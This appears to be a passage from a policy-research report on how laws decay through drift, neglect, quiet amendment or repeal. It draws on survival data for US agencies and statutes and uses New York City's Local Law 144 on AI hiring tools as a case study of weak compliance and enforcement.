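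Hacker expected drift under particular conditions, which he set out alongside three other ways a policy can change.

| | Little discretion, strong support for the policy | Wide discretion, weak support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **New laws are hard to pass** | Drift: circumstances change and the policy does not | Conversion: people turn the existing policy to other ends |
| **New laws are easier to pass** | Layering: legislators add a new policy beside the old one | Revision: legislators reform, replace or eliminate the policy |

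In Hacker's scheme, quiet nonenforcement is closer to conversion than to drift, because an official uses discretion to change how a law works. An attorney general usually has plenty of discretion, and a frontier AI law has few organized beneficiaries, so by Hacker's reasoning we should expect conversion wherever a legislature is deadlocked.

However, the boundary is not sharp. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) count it as drift when an agency's number of inspectors doesn't keep up with the activity it regulates. Suppose a state has two lawyers for AI cases now and still has two in 2030, when developers file ten times as many reports. Each report then gets a tenth of the attention, even though nobody decided to enforce less.

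Drift is difficult to prove. Waddan, Béland and Rocco (2015), in *Reassessing Policy Drift*, point out that a theory about hard-to-see inaction needs a high standard of evidence. A researcher has to show that the law's effect changed, that an update was possible, and, if the drift was deliberate, that somebody blocked the update. Otherwise almost any old law with disappointing results would count as drift.

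Galvin and Hacker studied drift in labor law, health care, welfare and disability insurance. They found that it also creates opposition, because people whom a drifting policy serves badly form new groups or change their tactics. Drift eventually led to major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labor law or disability insurance. However, these policies affected millions of people in ways they could feel, while a person whom an AI safety law has failed to protect may notice nothing until an accident happens.

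### What might keep a law alive

Some laws create groups that defend them, which political scientists call policy feedback. The usual example is Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people. President Lyndon Johnson signed it despite the medical profession's opposition, and retired people then became a powerful group with a reason to protect it. Hacker writes that policies last longer when they benefit organized groups, become the basis for people's major decisions, and lead to large organizations that are expensive to set up.

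Eric Patashnik studied what happened to reforms meant to serve the general public, such as airline deregulation and the Tax Reform Act of 1986. *Study of Policy Development* draws on his work to argue that researchers who look only at the dramatic passage of laws miss what happens afterward. Airline deregulation lasted. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around competition. The tax law removed many special deductions, but it created no comparable group with a stake in keeping them out, and later Congresses added new ones.

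Policy feedback is far from automatic. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer examined President Barack Obama's health care and financial reforms and called a reform's power to reshape politics "contingent, conditional, and contested". Galvin and Thurston go further, arguing that policies don't often generate their own political support.

Frontier AI laws pay no regular benefits, so feedback is most likely to come from people who earn a living from them. The yearly outside audit in Illinois will give auditing firms a reason to defend that requirement. Developers also hire staff to write safety frameworks, and those employees may come to value the work, but neither group is large. Auditors would also profit from audits that find nothing, as long as the law requires them, so their support could keep the law in force without keeping it effective.

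Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz (1984) gave a different reason for optimism in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, which distinguished two ways for Congress to supervise agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators routinely inspect an agency's work. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups complain, and act when someone does. This takes less work for Congress because other people do the watching. The fear of a complaint may also keep officials in line when nobody is complaining, so on this view a lack of hearings does not prove that Congress has neglected oversight.

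The theory predicts that attention will return when it is needed. In 2000, for instance, deaths linked to Firestone tires brought auto safety back before Congress, which within months passed a law requiring manufacturers to report signs of defects earlier. Feinstein finds in *Congress in the Administrative State* that oversight hearings have a sizable effect on what agencies do. Selin (2023) finds in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Some of that oversight follows no particular complaint, which counts against the idea that Congress relies mainly on alarms. It also suggests that Congress leaves agencies alone less than a low-attention theory would predict.

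Fire alarms, or complaints from interested parties, work only if someone has both the information to raise one and a reason to do so. In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) compare the problem to students who complain about unexpectedly low grades but never about high ones. Similarly, an AI developer will complain if the state investigates it too aggressively but keep quiet if the state ignores its missing reports. Advocacy groups could complain about weak enforcement, but they usually can't see inside the company. They may also raise false alarms, and officials who have answered several of these could ignore a real one. Cameron and Gordon, writing about elections, conclude that a challenger's warning helps voters only if they can check it with almost no effort. By that standard, an alarm works well when a safety framework is missing but poorly when the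 framework is misleading, which is harder to check.

After an alarm goes off, legislators still have to act. Hall and Miler (2008), in *What Happens After the Alarm?*, interviewed lobbyists who had worked on the EPA's plan, proposed in late 1996, to tighten limits on smog and soot. The lobbyists concentrated on legislators who already agreed with them and supplied the expertise and staff work needed to challenge or defend the agency. Those legislators then intervened more. Environmental and health groups succeeded in prompting legislators to intervene, but industry was more successful, and its advantage did not come from campaign contributions. A fight over one rule can't settle the general question, but it suggests that an alarm about weak enforcement would prompt the companies' allies to intervene too.

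*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) helps explain how decline and revival can both occur. A small circle of experts, officials and companies can run a policy for decades while outsiders ignore it. Then a crisis changes how people see the subject, new participants arrive, and each sign of public interest encourages politicians to create more of it. If this is right, a neglected law is likely to stay neglected for a long time and then recover quickly, though it would be hard to forecast when.

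### Why neglect is cheaper than repeal

Supporters of a state law can stop its repeal in committee, in either chamber or at the governor's desk, but they have no similar chance to stop its neglect. A law can go unenforced because the legislature keeps last year's budget and the attorney general gives lawyers other work, even if neither intends that result.

Edelman's theory also implies that repeal is politically risky. If a law reassures people, removing it may remind them why they were worried. People would then blame the repeal's sponsor for the next accident, whether or not the law could have prevented it. Galvin and Hacker similarly argue that, under drift, voters find it hard to trace inaction to particular people. To blame someone for it, voters would have to know what would have happened if the government had acted.

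Pressuring an enforcer also takes little effort. Hall and Miler note that legislative remedies need majority support in committee and on the floor, whereas a legislator can try to frighten an agency by criticizing it in public or writing it long letters. A few friendly legislators may be enough to make officials cautious. But legislators who want more enforcement can use the same tools, so ending neglect also takes little effort.

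Neglect is therefore the default when a law's opponents are weak or only mildly annoyed, but well-organized opponents may not settle for it.

Low attention also helps people change a law openly but quietly. The clause Hacker describes in the 1974 pension law passed virtually unnoticed but had enormous effects. Congress likewise cut the penalty for missing fuel-economy standards to zero in the large tax and spending law of July 2025. A few companies with good lobbyists can ask for a changed definition or a lower fine without having to persuade anybody to vote against safety. I therefore think any simple contrast between neglect and repeal fails.

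A quiet amendment still needs a bill and enough votes to pass, so quiet amendments should be most common where one party controls the government and legislators can attach them to large budget bills.

Companies may also want repeal because officials can revive a dormant duty. Suppose a company spends S dollars a year obeying a law and looks ten years ahead. A repeal campaign would cost $5 million and have a 20% chance of succeeding at once. Enforcement has already lapsed, but each year, starting with the first, there is a 10% chance that officials resume it for good. All these figures are invented. The chance that the lapse still holds in year t is 0.9^t, so the expected number of years without enforcement is:

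0.9 + 0.9² + ... + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 5.9

A company willing to ignore the dormant law expects to save 5.9 × S without lobbying. Successful repeal would free it from the law for the other 4.1 years, so a repeal campaign is worth 0.2 × 4.1 × S, or about 0.8 × S. The campaign pays only if obeying the law costs more than about $6 million a year.

A cautious company that keeps obeying the law gains nothing when enforcement lapses. A repeal campaign is worth 0.2 × 10 × S, or 2 × S, to that company, and is financially worthwhile once the law costs it more than $2.5 million a year. The companies most likely to seek repeal are therefore those that take the law seriously and find it expensive. If most of them are cautious, a lapse in enforcement also does less damage, because they keep obeying while they lobby.

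Other companies may want the law to stay. Weingast discusses the view that industries often seek regulation to protect themselves. He also discusses the economist George Stigler's evidence that the federal railroad regulator shielded existing carriers from truck competition in the 1920s and 1930s. Protection from small rivals is a weak motive for supporting frontier AI laws, because their heavier duties don't apply to smaller developers. But a developer that would publish a safety framework anyway loses nothing if its competitors must do the same. It may also prefer a mild state law to a harsher one. OpenAI has asked for a stronger law.

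Support of this kind makes repeal less likely, but it doesn't guarantee enforcement. A company can benefit from telling customers that the state regulates it while hoping that nobody checks its reports. A company that obeys the law and suspects that a rival doesn't has a reason to want enforcement. Its engineers know what a serious safety test involves, so it could be a better source of complaints than most advocacy groups. But when the law covers only a handful of companies, a developer that reports a rival should expect the rival to look for its mistakes in return.

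### When to expect each outcome

The likely outcome depends mainly on how hard it is to pass a new law, how much discretion the enforcer has, and whether anyone outside the government can detect violations and gain by reporting them.

| Outcome | Conditions that favor it |
|---|---|
| Quiet nonenforcement | A divided or busy legislature; one enforcer with wide discretion; violations that outsiders can't see |
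| Policy drift | Fixed numbers or definitions in the text; fast technical change; no automatic updates |
| Quiet amendment | One party in control; a large bill that must pass; a narrow change that a few companies want |
| Repeal | One party in control; high costs even for companies that expect no penalty; weak or divided supporters |
| Preemption | Companies facing different rules in many states; a friendlier government at a higher level |
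| Continued enforcement | Organized groups that benefit; money set aside for the work; people other than the enforcer who can sue |
| Revival | A visible accident; evidence that is easy to check; a law still in force; officials who can gain from acting |

Officials cannot neglect a law that has not yet taken effect. Until then, companies face the full cost of preparing for it, and the law has not yet created auditors, compliance staff or other defenders. Opponents therefore have the most to gain from repeal or postponement in the months after enactment. Colorado's legislature used that period to postpone its AI Act and then replace it. Once companies have paid to set up their procedures, they save less by getting rid of the law.

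Neglect can also make repeal easier. Hacker expected policies to become easier to eliminate if they lost their supporters or stopped achieving their goals. For example, an opponent could call a law useless paperwork because it had produced no cases in five years, and the people who might have defended it would have moved on to other work. A researcher who counted only the final vote would record the repeal but miss that the law had stopped working years earlier.

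## Long-run data on the survival of agencies, programs and statutes

Most statistics on what happens to policies after enactment count events that leave a public record, such as the abolition of an agency or the repeal of a section of a statute. Political scientists have compiled several such counts for the United States and a few for other countries. These counts are well suited to testing Downs's claim that institutions persist, and they show which political conditions tend to end a policy. They contain almost no information about how hard an agency works at enforcement.

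### Reorganization after the peak

In *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, Peters and Hogwood (1985) used the official directory of the US federal government to code 2,071 organizational changes between March 1933 and July 1982, including initiations, successions and terminations. An initiation creates a completely new organization. A succession replaces an organization with one or more others that deal with a similar problem or serve similar people, as when Congress replaced the Office of Economic Opportunity with the Community Services Administration in 1975. A termination abolishes an organization without replacing it.

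Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Commerce and agriculture policy changed most in the 1930s, during the New Deal, and defense policy in the 1940s. Environmental policy had no recorded changes before the 1960s, and two-thirds of its changes came in the 1970s. Natural resources had a less clear peak, with 29% of its changes in the 1970s and 26% in the 1930s.

Downs expected a problem to receive more public effort after its peak than before it. Peters and Hogwood could test this only where their data covered both sides of the peak, and they used five such areas. Activity in those areas averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before. The article does not show the calculation, but converting its published counts to changes per year and adding up the five areas gives 67%. The table shows the yearly rates for these areas and for housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but which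 Peters and Hogwood left out.

| Policy area | Peak decade | Changes per year before | Changes per year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Education | 1960s | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Housing | 1940s | 2.3 | 1.5 |

Results vary widely by policy area. Defense accounts for about half of the 66% overall increase, and the Cold War is a better explanation for that than any lasting effect of public concern in the 1940s. Activity in transportation fell, and adding housing reduces the overall increase to 43%. In education, the government created the most new bodies in the 1960s but made more changes of all kinds in the 1970s, so the "after" period contains the real peak. The data still support Downs's prediction, but much less strongly than the 66% figure alone would.

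After a peak, much of the activity consisted of replacing what the government had just built. In commerce, these replacements, called successions, rose from 38% of all changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood suggest that the original problem may have gone away, or that officials may have made mistakes while creating many organizations in a hurry. They also suggest that a government sometimes has to replace the body that runs a policy to develop it further, and that a new government sometimes has different priorities.

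A succession can therefore strengthen or weaken a policy, and the data don't distinguish between the two. If Congress merged an inspection office with 40 inspectors into a new bureau and funded only ten of them, the directory would list a new bureau and a researcher would record one succession. Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that a reorganization may change only the organization chart. They also noted that, conversely, the Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment without any significant change in its structure.

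The study measured organizational activity rather than budgets or staff numbers, because budgets often change for reasons unrelated to political interest, such as more people qualifying for a benefit. That was sensible for a study of political attention. But an agency needs money and staff to enforce a law, so a rise in organizational activity is not evidence that inspections increased.

### How often agencies end

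Herbert Kaufman found that only about 15% of the federal agencies operating in 1923 had disappeared by 1973, and for a long time this was the standard evidence that agencies last. His method made agencies look more durable than they were, because it missed any that were both created and abolished between those two years.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, corrected this by listing the agencies created between 1946 and 1997, including those that no longer existed. Of the 426 he found, 251 (59%) had been terminated by the end of 1997, although the article's text gives the share as 62%.

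Lewis then estimated the hazard rate, the probability that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. His main model covers 251 endings in 6,477 agency-years, an average of about 3.9% a year. If that rate stayed constant, about two-thirds of agencies would survive their first ten years.

An agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress. It rose most, more than tripling, when one party had full control at the agency's creation and the other party had full control later. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, which makes sense because Congress has to vote to abolish them.

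In rounded numbers, an agency with a 3% yearly risk of termination under a friendly president would face about 5% under a hostile one. Its chance of lasting ten years would fall from 74% (0.97^10) to 60% (0.95^10). Hostile presidents are a real threat, but most agencies would still survive a decade under them.

Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it lost its name, location and functions as a distinct body, even if its staff carried on with some of the same work elsewhere. For example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 and gave its remaining duties to a new Surface Transportation Board. The National Biological Service ended, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. The Bureau of Mines, by contrast, lost its staff and most of its functions. The 59% figure therefore overstates how often the government stopped doing the work, by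 an unknown amount.

Lewis also did not measure public attention. His model includes unemployment, war and party control, but it cannot show whether an agency was more likely to end once voters had forgotten it. He counted an agency as large if it had its own line in the budget, and having one made little reliable difference to survival. That measure does not distinguish a growing budget from one that Congress is slowly cutting.

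Congress can try to protect an agency by limiting the president's control over it. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that agencies with this protection tended to last longer than others. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization*, which traces every Swedish executive agency from 1960 to 2014, argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo the independence their predecessors gave them.

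Britain provides the most direct evidence on attention and survival. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied UK executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those with high media attention. Missing performance targets did not raise an agency's risk of being ended, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced. If ministers end agencies to distinguish themselves, they have little reason to end an obscure one, so obscurity may protect an agency from abolition even though it makes the agency easier to neglect.

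In the mathematical model in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004), creating an agency is risky because it may bungle its job or defy the people who created it. Abolishing it also has drawbacks, because the decision is irreversible and a replacement costs money. Politicians in such a model have reason to wait and learn more about an agency before they end it. This is a further reason to expect neglect, because officials who leave inspectors' jobs vacant can fill them again next year but cannot easily reopen an agency they have closed.

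### Programs and laws

An agency usually runs many programs, and Congress can end one without abolishing the agency. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied the federal domestic programs created between 1971 and 2003. They found that a program became more vulnerable when the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created it.

Even listing federal programs is hard. *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*, from the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes and spending, says policymakers have no complete and reliable picture of which programs exist. It also notes that programs often keep receiving money after their legal authorization has lapsed. This is the opposite of quiet nonenforcement, in which a law stays on the books but is not enforced.

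Statutes are easier to track because every change to the text is public. Congress amends existing laws tens of thousands of times in each two-year term, but major repeals are much rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, identified 89 from 1877 to 2012, an average of 1.3 per term. These included the repeal of the Chinese Exclusion Acts in the 1940s and of several New Deal laws in the 1990s.

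The largest effects on repeal came from the majority party's ability to get its own bills to a vote and from movement in the "gridlock interval", the range of existing policies that are safe because somebody with the power to block a change prefers them to the alternative. An election can move that range and leave an old law outside it, where it can be repealed. A party that had just won both chambers after a long time in the minority was especially likely to repeal laws. Ragusa and Birkhead describe repeals as long contests between two teams. That description fits the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, much better than it fits a reporting duty that neither party talks about.

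According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), the researchers searched historical newspapers and reference books for major repeals because no government publication catalogues them. This method will find famous repeal fights but will mostly miss a minor technology law that Congress repealed deep in a long budget bill.

Jordan Ragusa's earlier work used a lower threshold, the formal repeal of at least one provision. He tracked landmark federal laws enacted from 1951 to 2006. *The Likelihood of "Repealing Health Care"* (2010) reports that the risk of such a repeal rose for about five Congresses, or ten years, after enactment and then declined. Divided party control in the later Congress reduced the hazard by an estimated 25%, and having the enacting party still hold at least one chamber reduced it by an estimated 20%.

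This timing differs from that in Colorado, where the legislature replaced its AI Act before it took effect. It also seems to conflict with the idea that opponents gain most from repealing a law in its first months. Both could be right, because opponents of a landmark federal law may want to repeal it at once but lack the votes until they have won several elections. A state legislature doesn't need to wait for a change of party if the law's original sponsors have second thoughts.

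Ragusa applied his model to the Affordable Care Act in 2010. If Republicans won only the House that November, he estimated a 52% chance that the next Congress would repeal some part of the law. If they later won full control of the government, the chance rose to 69% for the Congress that followed. These estimates are high mainly because repealing any one provision would count, and he guessed that the law had perhaps 1,300. Republicans won only the House, and in 2011 Congress repealed the law's requirement that businesses report more of their payments to vendors. Ragusa had singled out that provision because even Democrats were turning against it.

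The main structure of the health law survived a drive for full repeal in 2017, but Congress or the courts repealed or scaled back several of its most consequential provisions, some before they took effect. Scheffler (2024) calls these provisions the law's "ghosts". Some disappeared with "remarkably little fanfare", including a tax on expensive employer health plans, which Congress postponed twice and then repealed in a large spending bill in December 2019. A study of full repeals would count the law as a survivor, while a study using Ragusa's threshold would count it as partly repealed from 2011 but would not record how much more it lost later.

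Amendment is more common and harder to interpret, since an amendment can strengthen a law. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, asked why Congress leaves some major laws alone and amends others soon after passage. They found that laws passed by a strong, unified coalition went longer without amendment. Divided government at enactment, or serious disagreement between the House and Senate, made an early amendment more likely. Later political conditions and court decisions also affected how long a law went unamended.

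Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government are more durable when followed for long enough. This appears to contradict the earlier finding, but that one concerns amendment, while Ragusa's concerns repeal. A compromise between rival parties may leave gaps that Congress soon has to fix by amending the law, but neither party is eager to repeal a law it helped write. Durability against repeal is probably more important to a company deciding whether to comply, since an amendment may leave its main duties unchanged.

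According to a description of their later project, Maltzman and Shipan point out that people who expect a law to change or disappear soon have less reason to spend money obeying it. A credible threat of repeal can therefore weaken a law years before any repeal passes, even if none ever does. An enforcer that also expects repeal may hesitate to start a long investigation.

### Public attention and enforcement effort

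Far fewer studies connect attention to what enforcers do. One of the most relevant is Maor and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's (2013) *The Effect of Salient Reputational Threats on the Pace of FDA Enforcement*, which measured how long two drug divisions of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to decide on warning letters, the notices sent to companies that appear to be breaking the law. The divisions decided faster when media coverage of the agency's consumer protection work became more critical, and more slowly when it became more favorable. The size of the effect depended on the amount of coverage.

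Nearly all of the criticism was that the divisions enforced too little, which explains why officials responded by acting sooner. This is evidence that outside pressure can change the pace of enforcement. But the outcome measured was speed, and faster letters do not necessarily mean more letters, better inspections or safer drugs. The tone of coverage mattered as well as the amount, so a count of news stories would predict that pace poorly. The FDA regulates products that most people use, and reporters follow it closely. An office that receives confidential reports from a handful of AI developers may get too little coverage, good or bad, for its reputation to depend on the press.

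Attention can also affect enforcement by shaping how legislators write laws. *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion* (Lavertu 2013) examined 247 significant federal laws from 1947 to 1992. It compared the share of provisions that handed policy decisions to executive agencies with the public's usual level of interest in each subject, measured by Gallup's question about the most important problem. By one measure, laws on low-attention subjects had 48% more delegating provisions than laws on high-attention ones. Attention predicted delegation much better than divided government did.

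Lavertu opens with the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law on financial regulation. One finance lobbyist thought the law settled no more than a quarter of the details. The Consumer Bankers Association stopped lobbying Congress well before passage to prepare for the fights inside the agencies, and a lobbyist for AARP, which represents older Americans, expected public outrage to matter less there. A law can thus pass because the public is angry, yet leave the important decisions until the public is no longer paying attention.

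However, most of Lavertu's result came from lasting differences between subjects, and the attention a subject had in the year of enactment mattered much less. The study shows that subjects the public rarely thinks about tend to produce laws that give officials more discretion, which is one of the conditions that make quiet nonenforcement easier. It does not show that a given law's enforcement weakened as interest in it fell. If the link between low attention and discretion also holds for states and for technology, the very low salience of AI in Gallup's polls is a reason to read a statute's enforcement provisions carefully.

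Fading attention can also help keep a law on the books. *How long do policy changes matter?*, which summarizes research on policies that went to referendums, finds that the outcomes persist and that declining salience best fits the data as an explanation. Interest rises around the vote, but afterward people stop thinking about the policy, so nobody gets around to reversing it.

This is the most useful result for the question of fading versus repeal, because it suggests that the same loss of interest can keep a law on the books and reduce the pressure to enforce it. Together with the British finding that media attention made ministers more likely to end agencies, it is evidence against assuming that a forgotten law will be repealed. The evidence is indirect, because a referendum on taxes or animal welfare differs from a technical statute that companies watch closely, and no study here tracks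 both whether a law stays on the books and how much effort officials put into enforcing it.

### Where survival data run out

These studies may overstate how much elections explain the decline of a technology law, partly because researchers can date an election or a repeal to the day but have no comparable date for when an attorney general's staff stopped reading incident reports.

Suppose a state has 100 technology laws, and its legislature repeals ten of them over ten years. A study of repeals would report a 90% survival rate whether officials enforce all of the other 90 or enforce only 30 and ignore violations of the remaining 60. In the second case, the ignored laws outnumber the repealed ones six to one. A better survival model could not distinguish the two cases, because data on repeals do not record enforcement.

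Lewis's method would miss real declines in enforcement in the same way. It would count the CFPB and the tax agency as survivors throughout, even though enforcement at both fell steeply. It can also make the opposite error, recording an agency as dead when its inspectors kept working elsewhere.

The rates are also hard to apply to state AI laws. Almost all of the American data concern federal bodies and laws, often the most prominent ones, whereas the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are state statutes with narrow duties. Applying Lewis's 3.9% a year to SB 53 would be a mistake, because California could drop the law without closing the attorney general's office, or keep it while the office worked on other things. It is more plausible that the direction of the political effects carries over, and that a law faces a greater risk of repeal when its opponents gain control of every point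 at which its supporters could block them.

To estimate how often enforcement of laws fades, a researcher would need a list of statutes not chosen for their fame, yearly staff and case counts for each one, and a measure of violations independent of the enforcer. Independent data on violations are the scarcest of the three. For many technology laws, outsiders have had to collect them by checking companies one by one for compliance.

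## Compliance audits of technology and AI laws

Audits of companies can show whether they obey a law, and audits of an agency's files can show whether it enforces one. But most of these audits happen only once, so they are poor evidence of whether compliance or enforcement has declined. An auditor who finds that an agency opened two investigations last year can't tell from that alone whether enforcement has collapsed from 40 investigations in the law's first year or was just as weak from the start. If it was weak from the start, a later loss of public interest can't be the cause.

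Researchers and state auditors have examined New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools. Their work makes it one of the best-documented examples of an AI law that few companies visibly obey.

### What Local Law 144 requires

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the City Council passed in November of that year, bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

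For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates the share of each racial, ethnic and sex group that the tool advances, then divides it by the share for the most successful group to get the impact ratio. In an example from the city's rules, the tool advances 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), which gives a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and fully comply with it, although the ratio might lead to a lawsuit under other laws.

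The penalty is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so one unaudited tool in use all year could cost up to $546,500 ($500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 364). Missing notices count as separate violations. The city's lawyers can bring cases, but the law gives job applicants no new right to sue.

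The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, wrote rules that limit which tools the law covers. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer bases half its decision on a software score and half on an interview, the law does not apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the interview. It would apply if the score counted for 51%, but nobody outside the company can see how much the score counts.

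### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices in October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began in July. The researchers listed employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the top 100 internship providers, and employers that had turned up in a pilot search for audits. They removed businesses far from New York and randomly chose 391 of the remaining 511. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its profiles on two job sites, as a determined applicant might. The researchers checked what the students found, and the consumer group Consumer Reports then emailed employers to ask about any audits or notices the search had missed.

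| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents.

The 5% figure may overstate how many large employers posted an audit, because the researchers deliberately included some that they knew had published one. Their pilot search had found audits from 14 employers. If all 14 were on the list of 511, a random draw of 391 would include about 11 of them, so more than half of the 18 audits could have come from employers the researchers already knew about. But the students may also have missed some audits, since two of the 26 employers that replied to the emails supplied audits that the search had not found. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to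 applicants.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. The researchers listed seven possible reasons for one:

- The employer does not use an automated hiring tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that the law does not cover its tool.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but has chosen not to publish it.
- It sends notices to candidates privately.
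- It has posted the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

Some employers that show no sign of compliance are breaking the law and others are acting legally, but outsiders cannot tell which. The researchers called this "null compliance". They could count the employers that had visibly complied, but could not calculate a compliance rate because nobody knew how many employers the law covered. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

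Some employers may have complied by giving up AI hiring tools. One told the researchers that it used them elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), others avoided them "even in the absence of enforcement". The law evidently changed these employers' behavior without any penalty, and a count of published audits would not show that effect.

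Auditors have provided better evidence of violations. In interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Any client that kept using the tool in the city was breaking the law. The published results also look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said many tools on the market, perhaps most, failed that standard. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool.

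Hiding a bad audit result can make financial sense, because a posted audit could become evidence in a discrimination suit that costs far more than the city's fines. The incentive to hide it is even stronger if the city rarely fines anyone. Violations were therefore likely, but neither the search nor the interviews show how common they were.

### What the state's auditors found

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, could examine the internal workings of the DCWP, the enforcing agency. The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, covered the first two years of enforcement, from July 2023 through June 2025. The Comptroller called the agency's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

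The DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during those two years, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). The auditors tested the process by calling 311, the city's help line. Three-quarters of their calls about the law never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

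The main reason for the low number of complaints is probably that applicants rarely know whether software rejected them, let alone how much weight an employer gave its score. Misdirected calls alone can't explain it. If real callers were misdirected as often as the auditors were, the two complaints received would mean about eight attempted, which is still very few for a city of more than eight million people.

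The auditors also repeated a DCWP review of 32 companies with published bias audits. The department had identified one case of noncompliance, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality, data and methods of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, and whether the results were properly posted.

The auditors counted 17 potential violations among the 32 companies, but one company can have several, so the count does not show that 17 companies, or 53%, broke the law. The 32 are also unusual, since most employers had published nothing. Companies that post an audit are probably more careful about the law than companies that ignore it, although many of those that ignore it may not be subject to it.

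The comparison is much better evidence about the DCWP than about employers. Two sets of reviewers looked at the same companies, and one found at least 17 times as many problems as the other. Null compliance can't account for the difference, because the companies had published documents that a reviewer could check. According to DLA Piper, the auditors blamed the department's procedures. The department had not used its formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office when deciding whether companies had broken the law.

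Accounts differ on whether the department could have done more without complaints. *Null Compliance* says enforcement depends on them and finds no power in the law for proactive investigations. Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's auditors considered proactive enforcement permissible but rarely used. The auditors have the better argument, at least about bringing cases, because the statute allows the city's lawyers to go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first. The statute doesn't say how the department should investigate, but the department needs no special power to review 32 public documents.

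The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, staff training, better tracking of complaints, and closer review of bias audits with help from the technology office. It also said it would check whether companies renewed their audits every year and would use interviews and demonstrations of the software in its investigations.

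The department would not study why it received so few complaints or create a process for finding violations without them. It also would not fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found, though it might look into some. These refusals weaken its other promises considerably, because they leave the department's claim about widespread noncompliance untested.

### No strong period to decline from

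In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council that the law had passed in the last month of Mayor Bill de Blasio's administration, which gave the department no new resources for it. She said the department had no particular expertise in AI or discrimination. It brought in the technology office to advise on the rules, held public hearings and roundtables, and took what she called an "education-first approach". She said it had not received many complaints.

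Mayuga's account and the Comptroller's audit both suggest that enforcement of Local Law 144 was weak from the start. The audit covers enforcement from its first month, and nothing in it suggests that the department once investigated vigorously and later stopped. The law is still in force and employers have probably continued to violate it, but it fails the third test for fading because there was no earlier period of stronger enforcement.

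According to Mayuga, the shortage of resources began with the administration in office when the Council passed the law. Lawmakers had given an inexperienced agency a difficult job without money to do it, so the problem existed before the public had time to lose interest. Interest could still have faded before enforcement began on July 5, 2023, nearly 20 months after the Council's vote. The DCWP spent part of that time writing the rules, and the city delayed the start twice.

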